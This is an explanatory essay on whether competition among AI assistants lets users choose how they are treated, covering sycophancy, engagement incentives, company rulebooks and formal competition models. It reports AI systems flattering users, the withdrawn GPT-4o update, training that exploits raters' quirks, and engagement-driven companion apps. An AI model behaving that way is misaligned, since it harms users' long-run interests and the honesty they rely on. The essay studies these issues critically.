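# Can consumer markets for AI assistants offer real choice in how the assistants treat their users?

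## How AI assistants differ in the way they treat users

AI assistants are conversational AI products that companies sell or give to the public. They include general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, which people use mainly for company. These products differ in price and capability. They also differ in how they treat users, including whether they flatter, challenge, befriend or manipulate them, and whether they ever encourage someone to stop. Treatment of users is much harder to compare than price.

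AI assistants can respond to the same request by flattering the user, staying neutral or challenging her. Suppose a woman asks late one evening whether she should send a message ending a ten-year friendship. Her friend forgot her birthday and has cancelled on her twice since the spring. A flattering assistant tells her that she has been patient long enough, that the friend is toxic and that the message is brave. A neutral one explains why people end or repair friendships, offers to edit the message, and takes no side. A challenging one points out that it has heard only her account, asks whether the friend knows she is hurt, and suggests waiting until morning to send the message.

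The flattering reply is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when the facts or their interests do not warrant it. If the friend had been stealing from her, "you are right to end it" would be good advice rather than sycophancy, and the assistant that challenged her would be letting her down. An assistant might also tell her that it cares about her and would never forget her birthday. This is relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend or partner, for example by claiming feelings or showing personal interest. An assistant can do this whether it flatters users, challenges them or stays neutral.

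Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations from March and April 2026, people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. Claude's replies were sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. One frequent fault was agreeing that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Another Claude model did the grading, and the sample covers only one company's users, so the figures can't be used to rank Claude against its rivals.

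### Where the differences come from

AI assistants treat users differently partly because of how companies train them. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. Companies then usually ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer, and train the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

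This process can amplify a small bias among the raters. Suppose they prefer the flattering reply to a message like the woman's in 55 comparisons out of 100. A model that copied their preferences would flatter about half the time, but one trained to win the comparison may flatter nearly every time, because the flattering reply is always more likely to win. It has then learned to exploit what Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls "quirks in the human evaluators", without giving better advice.

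OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced that it had withdrawn the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in future feedback. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A developer can also train directly for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, did so explicitly.

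Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It rules out sycophancy and even white lies, such as pretending to like an unwelcome gift. It accepts reliance on Claude that the user "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who wants working code may not want a lesson in programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. On flattery, Askell said in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that it is all right to say something "that's hard to hear", and that doing so can be a way of caring for the person.

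OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. The new version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the woman's message. OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. In its example, which closely resembles her case, a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user consider it, but it should not treat its own forecast of the user's later opinion as a decision the user has already made.

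On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same answer to her question. Mowshowitz thinks their approaches differ, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic trying to form a character. He regrets that OpenAI treated instructions such as "love humanity" as matters of style and dropped them. Microsoft issued its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

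A rulebook describes how a company intends its assistant to behave, so a buyer cannot tell from it alone how the assistant does behave. Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith say something similar about Claude. The rules influence behavior but do not fully determine it. To make Claude less sycophantic on relationship questions, Anthropic's researchers wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways users pressure it, had the model produce two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the replies against the constitution. In a deliberately hard test, the next version, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic on these questions half as often as Opus 4.6. The researchers cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because much else changed between versions.

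Instructions given after training also shape how an assistant treats its users. A company or developer can write a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation begins and the user usually can't see. One line in it can make the same model brisk or doting. Users can also give instructions, either in the chat or as a saved setting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks all these instructions. A few hard rules apply to everyone, and most of the rest are defaults, which people get without choosing them. Tone can shift with context, but truthfulness and objectivity give way only to an explicit request. The October revision keeps that distinction. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can request an answer from one point of view, but that the model shouldn't assume they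 want one just because it guesses they would enjoy hearing it. So if ChatGPT works as OpenAI intends, an angry user can get it to take her side by asking, but not by her tone alone.

### Three kinds of choice

Someone who dislikes how an assistant treats her has three kinds of options. She can switch to another company's assistant. She can change her current assistant's settings, for instance by saving an instruction to criticise her reasoning before agreeing with it. Or she can choose a specialised product, such as a study tutor, a coaching app or a prayer companion, that one firm has built on another firm's model.

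Changing settings is the easiest option, but it requires the most foresight. The woman would have to decide in advance that she wants to hear objections, and then leave the setting alone when she no longer wants to hear them. The developer of a specialised product can make that decision for her. Both large companies give the firms that build on their models considerable freedom. OpenAI lets developers direct their applications within its boundaries, and Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to respect a developer's reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. A developer can therefore offer something sterner or more indulgent than ChatGPT. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, but that promise does not cover other developers' products.

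App stores offer less variety than the number of apps suggests. Ten coaching apps that run on one model will tend to behave alike. If the model agrees with users whenever they argue back, a paragraph of instructions from the developer may not fix it.

### The market in late 2026

ChatGPT has the largest audience. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put it at 1.2 billion people a week in November. Google announced in August that Gemini had passed a billion a month. Smaller rivals have grown faster. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Claude's monthly users rose by 640% over a year and Meta AI's by 973%, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok, Perplexity and the Chinese DeepSeek also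 compete for general users.

Market share depends heavily on what one counts. Sensor Tower counts monthly users. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest breakdown of Sensor Tower's June estimates. Similarweb, another analytics firm, counts website visits. The firm Graphite used Similarweb's data to add up website and app sessions for six chatbots, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the results.

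| What the firm counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Monavista Daily |
| Website visits worldwide, autumn 2026 | below two-thirds | about 25% | 11.7% | International Business Times |
| Website and app sessions, six chatbots, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |

A person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts equally for both in a tally of users, but seventy to one for ChatGPT in a tally of sessions. Counting users therefore makes the market look open, while counting sessions makes it look like one dominant product with several occasional alternatives. Sessions are probably the better guide to how assistants treat people from day to day, though Graphite's count leaves out Meta AI, Copilot and the companion apps, of which XiaoIce, Replika and Character.ai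 each have millions of active users.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, identifies three business strategies in app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. OpenAI pursues scale, earning substantial revenue from a very large number of people. Google charges little for Gemini directly and bundles it with Android phones, Gmail and Search to support its wider business. Anthropic has far fewer users and earns much more from each. OpenAI has since begun to sell advertising as well as subscriptions, and about 17% of ChatGPT's active users were seeing advertisements by June 2026, according to Monavista Daily.

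These arrangements give companies different incentives. A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount however long the subscriber talks to the assistant, while advertising income tends to rise with the time people spend. A bundled assistant earns money for its owner by keeping people using the owner's other products. OpenAI says it aims to optimise ChatGPT's responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but that commitment doesn't specify who decides which time is beneficial, or by what standard.

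### Three standards for "good for the user"

The simplest standard is satisfaction in the moment, meaning whether the user liked the reply, gave it a thumbs-up and came back. Companies can measure this at little cost across millions of conversations. It also rests on a respectable theory, revealed preference, which assumes that what people choose shows what is good for them. An outsider usually has no better source of knowledge about people's lives that would justify overruling their choices.

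People want different things at different times. Present bias is the tendency to give immediate pleasure more weight than one would have given it when planning ahead. Knox and colleagues use the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving the smoker a cigarette satisfies the first wish and defeats the second. Anthropic and OpenAI both appeal to a standard of reflective endorsement, which gives priority to the wish the person would stand by after thinking it over. By this standard, the woman's reply was good if she is glad of it some weeks later, when she is calmer.

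Relying on users' reflection has weaknesses too. Someone has to guess in advance what users would conclude, which is why OpenAI worries about paternalism. Months of conversation with an assistant can also change the person reflecting. For example, a woman whose assistant has told her every night that her friends don't deserve her may agree on reflection.

Religions and some philosophies offer a fuller idea of a good life, by which even a person's reflective wishes can be judged. A Christian who believes she owes her friend forgiveness has a reason not to send the message even if sending it would leave her calm and content for years. Her church might consider both the flattering and the neutral reply failures, and might find the challenging one inadequate because it appeals only to her own second thoughts. The secular list from Knox and colleagues goes some way in this direction by including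 autonomy, the depth of a person's human relationships, belonging to a group, and contact with the physical world.

All three standards bear on long-run wellbeing, which is how a person's life goes over months and years. Satisfaction in the moment is at best weak evidence of it. The other two differ on whether the person or the tradition is the final judge of it. A company with a billion users can hardly adopt one tradition's account. Anthropic looks for common ground instead, and Askell told Axios that people across cultures dislike manipulation and like others to look out for them without being paternalistic. That is plausible, but it does not settle whether the woman should forgive her friend.

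### What real choice would require

Having many AI assistants to choose from gives users a choice in how they are treated only if the assistants differ in how they treat users. If every assistant would praise a user's message, it doesn't matter which one she opens. Uniformity would do less harm if every assistant treated people well, but a user who wanted one that reflected her own tradition's idea of a good life still couldn't find it.

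A user must also know how assistants differ, and she learns less about this from experience than one would expect. If she sends a message and loses a friend, she never learns what would have happened had she waited until morning. Advice about whether to send it is a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, like much of what a mechanic or a surgeon sells. Buyers of credence goods often rely on the recommendations of a group they trust, such as a church, a union or a consumer organisation, but such a group may not be able to judge assistants any better than she can.

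To have a real choice, a user must also be able to act on what she knows about the assistants. A switching cost is what a user loses in money, effort, saved data or attachment by moving to another assistant. It may be trivial for someone who uses a chatbot to convert recipes. It can be high for someone whose assistant remembers two years of private conversations, and higher still if she has come to think of it as a friend.

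Finally, the choice should be one the user would stand by later. Without this condition, a person who repeatedly picks a flattering assistant and regrets it would count as well served. People may still choose comfort over challenge and meet the condition. A widower might pick a gentle, agreeable companion app. If he knows what it is, could leave it without much loss, and is still glad of it a year later, he has made a real choice, even if his priest or his daughter wishes he had chosen differently.

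## The case that competition will serve users

The simplest reason to trust the market is that people stop using products that make their lives worse. Sotala (2023), in *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, applied this argument to an especially hard case, people who fall in love with chatbots. Sotala, who disclosed that he worked for a company developing coaching chatbots, collected stories from users. One lonely newcomer to a big city talked to ChatGPT late into the night for three weeks, then deleted it because she could tell something was wrong. A married man said that the affection he got from a companion app had made him kinder to his wife and kept his family together.

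### People leave what harms them

Sotala thinks this kind of attachment is closer to infatuation than to long-term addiction. Like a starving person who finds food, someone whose emotional needs have gone unmet for years may think of nothing else for a while, but eventually she has had enough and turns to other things.

In the comments on his essay *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Sotala argued that people mostly know what is bad for them, even when they find it hard to stop. He noted that a chatbot that will discuss anything will also discuss a user's worry that she talks to it too much, so the openness that attracts people can also help them cut back. A company could build a manipulative chatbot, but he thought that if users found out, they would "flock to the more wholesome competitors". Healthy and successful people would prefer the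 wholesome products, which would raise those products' status. He expected manipulative chatbots to hook some people, perhaps about as many as other vices already do, but to lose market share over time.

Another participant was much more pessimistic and asked what companies have a financial reason to build. Facebook survived a huge backlash, and its better-behaved rivals start with less money and fewer features. Lotteries still exist although everyone knows what is wrong with them. The people most drawn to chatbots may also be doing worse than average, and so be less able to leave.

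Sotala replied that Facebook is a poor comparison because its value to each user comes from the other people on it, so leaving means leaving friends behind. A chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use it. He compared chatbots to computer games instead. Some games make a lot of money by keeping a minority of players hooked, but a player who dislikes one game can buy another, and small studios do well alongside the big ones. If assistants follow the same pattern, the purely engagement-driven ones will keep a minority of users while the rest of the market competes on value.

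In 2025 Sotala himself became more pessimistic, after reading about the thousands of people who raved about GPT-4o during its sycophantic period. He still thought Facebook was the wrong comparison, but he now compared the situation to communities that hold on to badly mistaken beliefs, whose members don't feel trapped. He thought a surprisingly large number of people might sincerely believe that a flattering chatbot was good for them. Outsiders' disdain would not drive them away, just as the disdain of educated people did not stop the anti-vaccine movement.

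Given that concession, the argument still works for products that people use but resent, such as a companion app that makes them feel guilty for logging off. It is much weaker for products that harm people who are pleased with them, which include most sycophantic assistants.

### How rival biases can cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) make a more formal argument in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, one that doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. They assume that every company supplying an AI assistant wants something different from what the user wants. They prove that she can still do nearly as well as she would with an assistant designed only for her good, as long as the companies' biases differ in the right way.

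Their example is a doctor who consults AI assistants about treatment. A drug company owns or sponsors each assistant. Each company wants patients to recover, but it also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are three companies, and each values a prescription of its own drug at 0.3 on top of the benefit to the patient. The average of the three companies' aims gives every drug the same bonus of 0.1, so it ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

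In the model, each provider first commits to a conversation policy, a fixed rule for how its assistant responds to anything a user might say. Training and releasing an AI model is roughly such a commitment. The user observes the policies, decides how to use them, learns what she can, and acts. Providers care about her action, and each chooses its policy knowing that the others are choosing theirs. Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own policy.

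Write u(a, y) for the user's utility, meaning how good the result is for her on a scale from 0 to 1, when she takes action a and the state of the world is y. Write U₁(a, y) to Uₖ(a, y) for the utilities of the k providers. The market satisfies the condition if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

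In words, some weighted average of the providers' aims comes within ε of the user's aims, apart from a constant c that doesn't affect anyone's choices. No single provider's aims have to be close to hers. In the doctor's case, the weights are 1/3 each, c is −0.1 and ε is zero.

Averaging cancels biases that point in different directions, but not a bias that all the providers share. Suppose the best treatment is rest, which no company sells. In the average, every drug still gets its bonus of 0.1 and rest gets nothing, so the average leans towards prescribing a drug.

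### What follows from the condition

The result closest to an ordinary consumer's position concerns a user who compares the assistants and then uses only the best one. In every equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. Suppose she did worse than that. Any provider could then win her by switching to the policy that is best for her, which would raise her utility by more than 2ε. The weighted average of the providers' utilities tracks hers to within ε before and after the switch, so it would rise too. But in equilibrium no provider gains from changing its policy, so the switch would leave each of them no better off and the average could not rise, which is a contradiction.

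The same bound holds for a user who consults all the assistants before acting, if a perfectly aligned assistant could teach her which action is best. It would then make no difference which provider told her. In this setting, having varied assistants is not enough if their providers don't compete. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence attorney. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Her utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities, so the condition holds perfectly.

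If each lawyer prepares as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The attorney passes off half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3 instead of 2. A prosecutor who knew what the attorney was doing would double his payoff by revealing the truth. Asking two chatbots the same question may therefore protect a user less than she expects, unless the companies behind them are responding to each other.

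Collina and colleagues also allow for a user who makes mistakes. She honestly reports her current estimates at each turn of the conversation, then chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated utility). She is more likely to choose actions she rates higher, and she makes fewer mistakes when λ is larger. Her loss is at most 2ε, plus 1/λ times the logarithm of the number of actions, plus a term for what she fails to learn from the conversation. The proof assumes that her knowledge and the assistants' overlap, so that each adds less information once she has the other.

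With four actions and a λ of 50, she loses less than 0.03 through mistakes in choosing. The learning term is much less reassuring, because with four actions the formula brings it below 0.1 only after more than 700 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It also covers only random mistakes in choosing, so it doesn't account for a steady taste for flattery.

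### Whether real biases differ enough

One way to satisfy the condition is for every developer to aim for the user's good and make random errors. The average of enough assistants will then be close to that aim, but the number needed can be large. With ten possible actions, ten states of the world, an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives 415 independently trained assistants. The errors must also be independent, and companies that train on similar human ratings will probably all err towards flattery.

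A well-weighted mix of assistants can approximate what a user wants with far fewer assistants than a plain average needs. Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios under one prompt and under 100 rewordings of it. The original prompt stood in for the user, and the rewordings for imperfectly aligned assistants. The best weighted mix had about half the squared error of the best single rewording, and it used only about 18 of the 100 when the weights did not have to add up to 1. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the best mix cut the error by more than 70%, while a plain average did worse than the best single rewording.

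They then compared individual Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys, on subjects such as gender, race and climate, with those of nine language models. Weighted mixes of the models came closer to a person's answers than any single model did, and the fit generally improved as they added models. This is decent evidence that models' opinions vary enough for the condition to be plausible on public questions. We can infer little from it about whether companies' biases about flattery or time spent cancel out, because those come from how the companies earn money and collect feedback.

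Finally, they computed equilibria in small artificial markets with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theory predicts and usually did better. In most cases she gained significantly when a second provider joined the first, which is encouraging for a market with only a few large companies.

### One policy for everyone or one for each user

So far the model covers a single user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things, each of whom picks one assistant. Each provider now cares about what all the users do. The condition is now that each provider's utility is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's utility is close to a non-negative weighted sum of the different providers' parts for her.

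If providers can give each user her own policy, then in every equilibrium each user gets at least what she would get from a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the relevant providers know, apart from small error terms. This is because a provider can improve its offer to one user without changing anything for the others, so if any user were badly served, some provider would gain by offering her something better. The condition has to hold only for some group of providers, and new users with unusual preferences don't weaken the guarantee for existing ones.

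The guarantee can fail under the same condition when each provider uses a single policy for everyone. Collina and colleagues construct a market with two providers and two users, here called Ann and Ben, who need to know the same fact. One provider wants Ann to learn it but cares three times as much about keeping Ben uninformed and inactive. The other has the same preferences with Ann and Ben swapped. Neither provider can tell one user without telling the other, so both prefer to say nothing. Their silence is an equilibrium, and it can leave Ann and Ben with almost none of the benefit they could have had.

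A stronger condition fixes this problem. If each provider's utility is close to a non-negative weighted sum of the users' utilities, and providers can reveal everything they know, a single policy serves every user well. But adding one user can break this guarantee. In the survey data, with demographic groups in place of individual users, Collina and colleagues found that the weaker condition fitted better as the number of models grew, though some groups were consistently harder to match. The error for the stronger condition was roughly 30% to 40% larger. These are average errors, but the theorems require a limit on the worst-case error, so a good fit is necessary but not sufficient for the guarantee.

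Consumer assistants combine the two arrangements by using memory and saved instructions to adapt a shared model to each person. On this theory, more adaptation is better because the assistant can then offer comfort to a widower and criticism to a student, if that is what each wants. But a company that knows a user well can also tailor its flattery to her. In the theoretical model, her ability to recognise a better offer from a rival protects her from this.

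### Whether biases about engagement cancel

Neither paper discusses engagement, so the following example and its numbers are illustrative, not a result from Collina and colleagues. Let W be the user's welfare, and let T be the share of her evening that she spends with an AI assistant, from 0 to 1. Each provider values W + bT, where b measures how much it gains or loses from her time. A company that sells advertising has a b of +0.3. A company that charges a flat fee has a b of −0.1, because each extra hour adds to its computing costs. If the advertising company has a weight of 1/4 and the flat-fee company has a weight of 3/4, the biases cancel: 1/4 × 0.3 − 3/4 × 0.1 = 0. The weighted average of what the two companies value is then exactly her welfare, and ε is zero.

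Suppose she now spends 0.8 of her evening with an engaging assistant and her welfare is 0.5. With a calmer assistant, she would spend 0.4 of her evening on it and her welfare would rise to 0.6.

| What each outcome is worth | Engaging assistant | Calmer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| To the advertising company (b = +0.3) | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| To the flat-fee company (b = −0.1) | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average (1/4 and 3/4) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

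The advertising company would rather she stayed. The flat-fee company gains by offering the calmer assistant, and she switches to it. If the flat-fee company later cut her off after five minutes when she needed help, the advertising company would have a reason to offer her more time.

If every b is positive, no weights can cancel the bias, because an average of positive numbers is positive. No company sells logging off, just as nobody sells rest in the doctor's case. Her loss then depends on how biased the least biased company is. If one company is at +0.3 and another at +0.1, she does best by putting all the weight on the second, which makes ε 0.05 and limits her loss to 0.1. If both companies are at +0.3, ε is 0.15 and neither gains by offering the calmer assistant.

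The argument therefore works best when at least one serious competitor doesn't profit from users spending more time with its assistant. It is unclear whether subscription companies fit that description, because extra use raises their computing costs, but heavy users may also be the most likely to renew.

The model also leaves out the most ordinary reason to compete, which is that a real company earns nothing from an evening the user spends with a rival. In the model, providers care about what the user does whichever assistant she picks, so the advertising company values her evening even when she spends it with a rival. Two real advertising companies would each have a reason to offer the calmer assistant to the other's users, since 0.4 of someone's evening is better than none of it. This is Sotala's argument again, and this kind of competition can protect users even when every b is positive.

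Either way, she has to choose the calmer assistant when a company offers it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a user who uses the assistants optimally and draws the right conclusions from what she learns. Suppose instead that she overrates time with an assistant as much as the advertising company does, and judges each product by W + 0.3T. She will score the engaging assistant at 0.74 and the calmer one at 0.72, and keep the engaging one. The theorems would then apply to the utility she perceives, so competition would favour the assistant she mistakenly prefers. Present bias and hidden quality are reasons to expect such mistakes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also found that optimising language models to win over audiences can make them less aligned, even when they are instructed to stay truthful.

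The assumption is more realistic for some buyers than others. A hospital can test several assistants for months before it signs a contract. A woman deciding late at night whether to end a friendship can't do that, and the assistant she picked may change with the next update, as ChatGPT did in April 2025.

### How much room competition leaves

A more modest hope is that the market will leave companies free to treat users well. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that competition only loosely constrains AI character, meaning the stable dispositions, such as honesty or obedience, that shape what an AI system does when considerations conflict. They are mainly concerned with coups, wars and the concentration of power, but much of their argument also applies to how assistants treat users.

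They point out that companies with very different cultures succeed in business, and that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. They expect only a handful of companies to lead the field. AI may also change too quickly for the market to weed out choices that cost a company only a little profit.

Companies may lose almost no customers by making some good choices. MacAskill and Davidson imagine an assistant that encourages people to reflect on their values, which mildly annoys some users but not enough to make them switch. Users often have no firm idea of what they want. Someone who asks an assistant how to vote may have only weak views on how to think the question through, and would be happy with many kinds of answer. The woman with the message to her friend probably has similarly weak preferences. She may be annoyed if her assistant suggests waiting until morning,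 but she is unlikely to cancel her subscription over it.

Early choices may also have lasting effects, because the public doesn't yet have firm expectations of AI. MacAskill and Davidson think people could come to expect AI systems to have ethical commitments or to be pure instruments, and that companies would build to whichever expectation took hold. The same could happen with flattery, since people may find flattery creepy or frankness rude depending on which they are used to.

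This argument is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. It depends on most users staying when an assistant irritates them a little, whereas Sotala's argument and that of Collina and colleagues depend on users noticing poor treatment and leaving. People who put up with some unwelcome frankness will probably put up with some unwelcome flattery too, which leaves careless companies as free to treat users worse as conscientious ones are to treat them better. How an assistant treats its users would then depend more on the company's aims than on users' choices. Variety isn't certain either, since the leading companies may copy what works for each other, as MacAskill and Davidson note.

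MacAskill and Davidson also set out the case against their own view. Profit, user satisfaction and public approval may push all the leading systems into a narrow range of characters, perhaps including sycophantic ones. Or companies may let users customise character, so that each gets what she prefers. Users can also override a character they dislike by changing the instructions or retraining the model. MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures significantly limit what a company can choose, but think the remaining choices could still make a big difference.

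Their argument is most convincing for events such as a constitutional crisis, which are too rare for the market to shape what an AI does in them. But flattery can come up in any conversation, and companies soon see how users react to it. If competition tightly constrains any part of an assistant's character, it is probably the tendency to flatter.

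## The case that markets reward short-run appeal

Competition rewards whatever leads people to pick a product and keep using it, which can differ from what is good for them for several unrelated reasons. People may act against their own plans, be unable to see a product's later effects, check only the answers that surprise them, or use a product mainly because everyone else does. These problems need different remedies, since fixing one can leave another in place.

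### Why more use need not mean more benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a salad bowl would be much less risky, because people rarely eat salad against their better judgment. Online companies are in the host's position because they infer what people want from what they consume. The paper models a company that cares only about its users' welfare and shows that it can still make them worse off if it relies on usage figures, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem.

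In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of her. The other self plans ahead, and the model counts only its gains and losses as her real benefit. She goes through a series of items, which are posts or videos in the paper but could also be an assistant's replies. Four numbers describe her visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the planning self.
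- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the planning self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The visit has two phases. The first lasts until the planning self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second phase she would like to leave, but each item may still pull her into another. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Her expected benefit S and the expected length of her visit T are therefore:

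S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the planning self never opens the app, so the length of the visit and the benefit are both zero. Otherwise, a higher p makes the visit longer and the benefit smaller. For illustration, suppose W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit (T) | Benefit to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
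| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A company that watched only the middle column would think it was doing better and better until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p varies, the value of p that produces the most use leaves the user with no benefit.

Now suppose the company leaves p at zero and makes its product interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 8/9. Her visit again grows from five items to nine, but her benefit is now 18 instead of 6. The company can't distinguish these two cases by the length of her visits.

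More generally, if the most-used version of a product isn't the most beneficial one, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. An example of the second is someone who watches a string of poor videos to learn how to pair her earphones with her phone. Similarly, an assistant that takes ten vague messages to say what one clear message could say gets more use while giving less per message. Use is a good guide to benefit when the items on offer are about equally valuable and none is very moreish. That may be roughly true of an assistant that converts recipes, but it is less likely to be true of a companion app.

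Assistants may be easier to stop using than video feeds, because the user has to write something before getting another reply. In an extension of the model, having to choose the next item interrupts impulsive use, though previews of what is coming can restart it. An assistant that ends every reply with a tempting question or offer probably has an effect closer to that of the previews.

Companies can address this by measuring something other than use. They can survey users about their satisfaction and check whether it rises or falls with longer visits. They can ask users how long they had meant to stay. They can suggest a break, and if many people leave right away, the product is probably keeping them longer than they want. They can also count the people who stay away, since long visits by a shrinking group of users are a bad sign.

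Competition might help too, although Kleinberg and colleagues model only one platform. In their model, a user's planning self decides whether to open the app and foresees how the visit will go, so she should prefer a rival that tempts her less to keep using it. This protection is weaker when a product can reach her without her opening it, as an assistant inside a messaging app can. It also depends on her knowing how good each product is for her.

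### Quality that buyers cannot see

Much of what assistants provide is a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Suppose a company spends a year improving its assistant's advice about relationships, so that fewer users drop friends they would later miss. Users can't tell that the better advice saved a friendship, so hardly anyone subscribes because of it. If a rival spends the same money on faster replies and a warmer voice, users notice within a minute. The first company may still do the work out of conscience, but it has little commercial reason to.

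The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that companies have less incentive to reduce harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Even factual reliability is hard to judge before buying. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that consumers can't easily anticipate how often a product will make things up, and that some companies exaggerate what their products can do.

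People object to faults they can see. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app-store reviews, found that 91% of comments about advertisements, most of them about Microsoft Copilot, were negative, as were 73% of comments about pricing and subscriptions. A company that reads its reviews will learn that people dislike advertisements inside an assistant, but not that the assistant talked a user out of a reconciliation, because the user doesn't realize that it did.

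*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose among AI systems of hidden quality. Economists call such a market a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car. In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned little from round to round.

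Showing each system's accuracy, which was only half of what determined its quality, helped people avoid the lemons. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. In a market full of lemons, participants with full information avoided them, but delegated only about 58% of the tasks to systems that were right 90% of the time. They ended up about 20% worse off than if they had delegated everything.

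These results are encouraging for simple labels, but the experiment concerned accuracy, which can be scored. No comparable score exists for how an assistant affects a person's life over a year. The lack of one also weakens the usual theory of why sellers voluntarily disclose quality. In that theory, the best seller publishes its score to stand out, then the second best publishes its own to avoid being taken for worse, and so on until only the worst stay silent. This depends on a score that buyers can verify. Without one, as Erlei and colleagues point out, AI companies can publicise favourable benchmarks and say little about their products' limitations.

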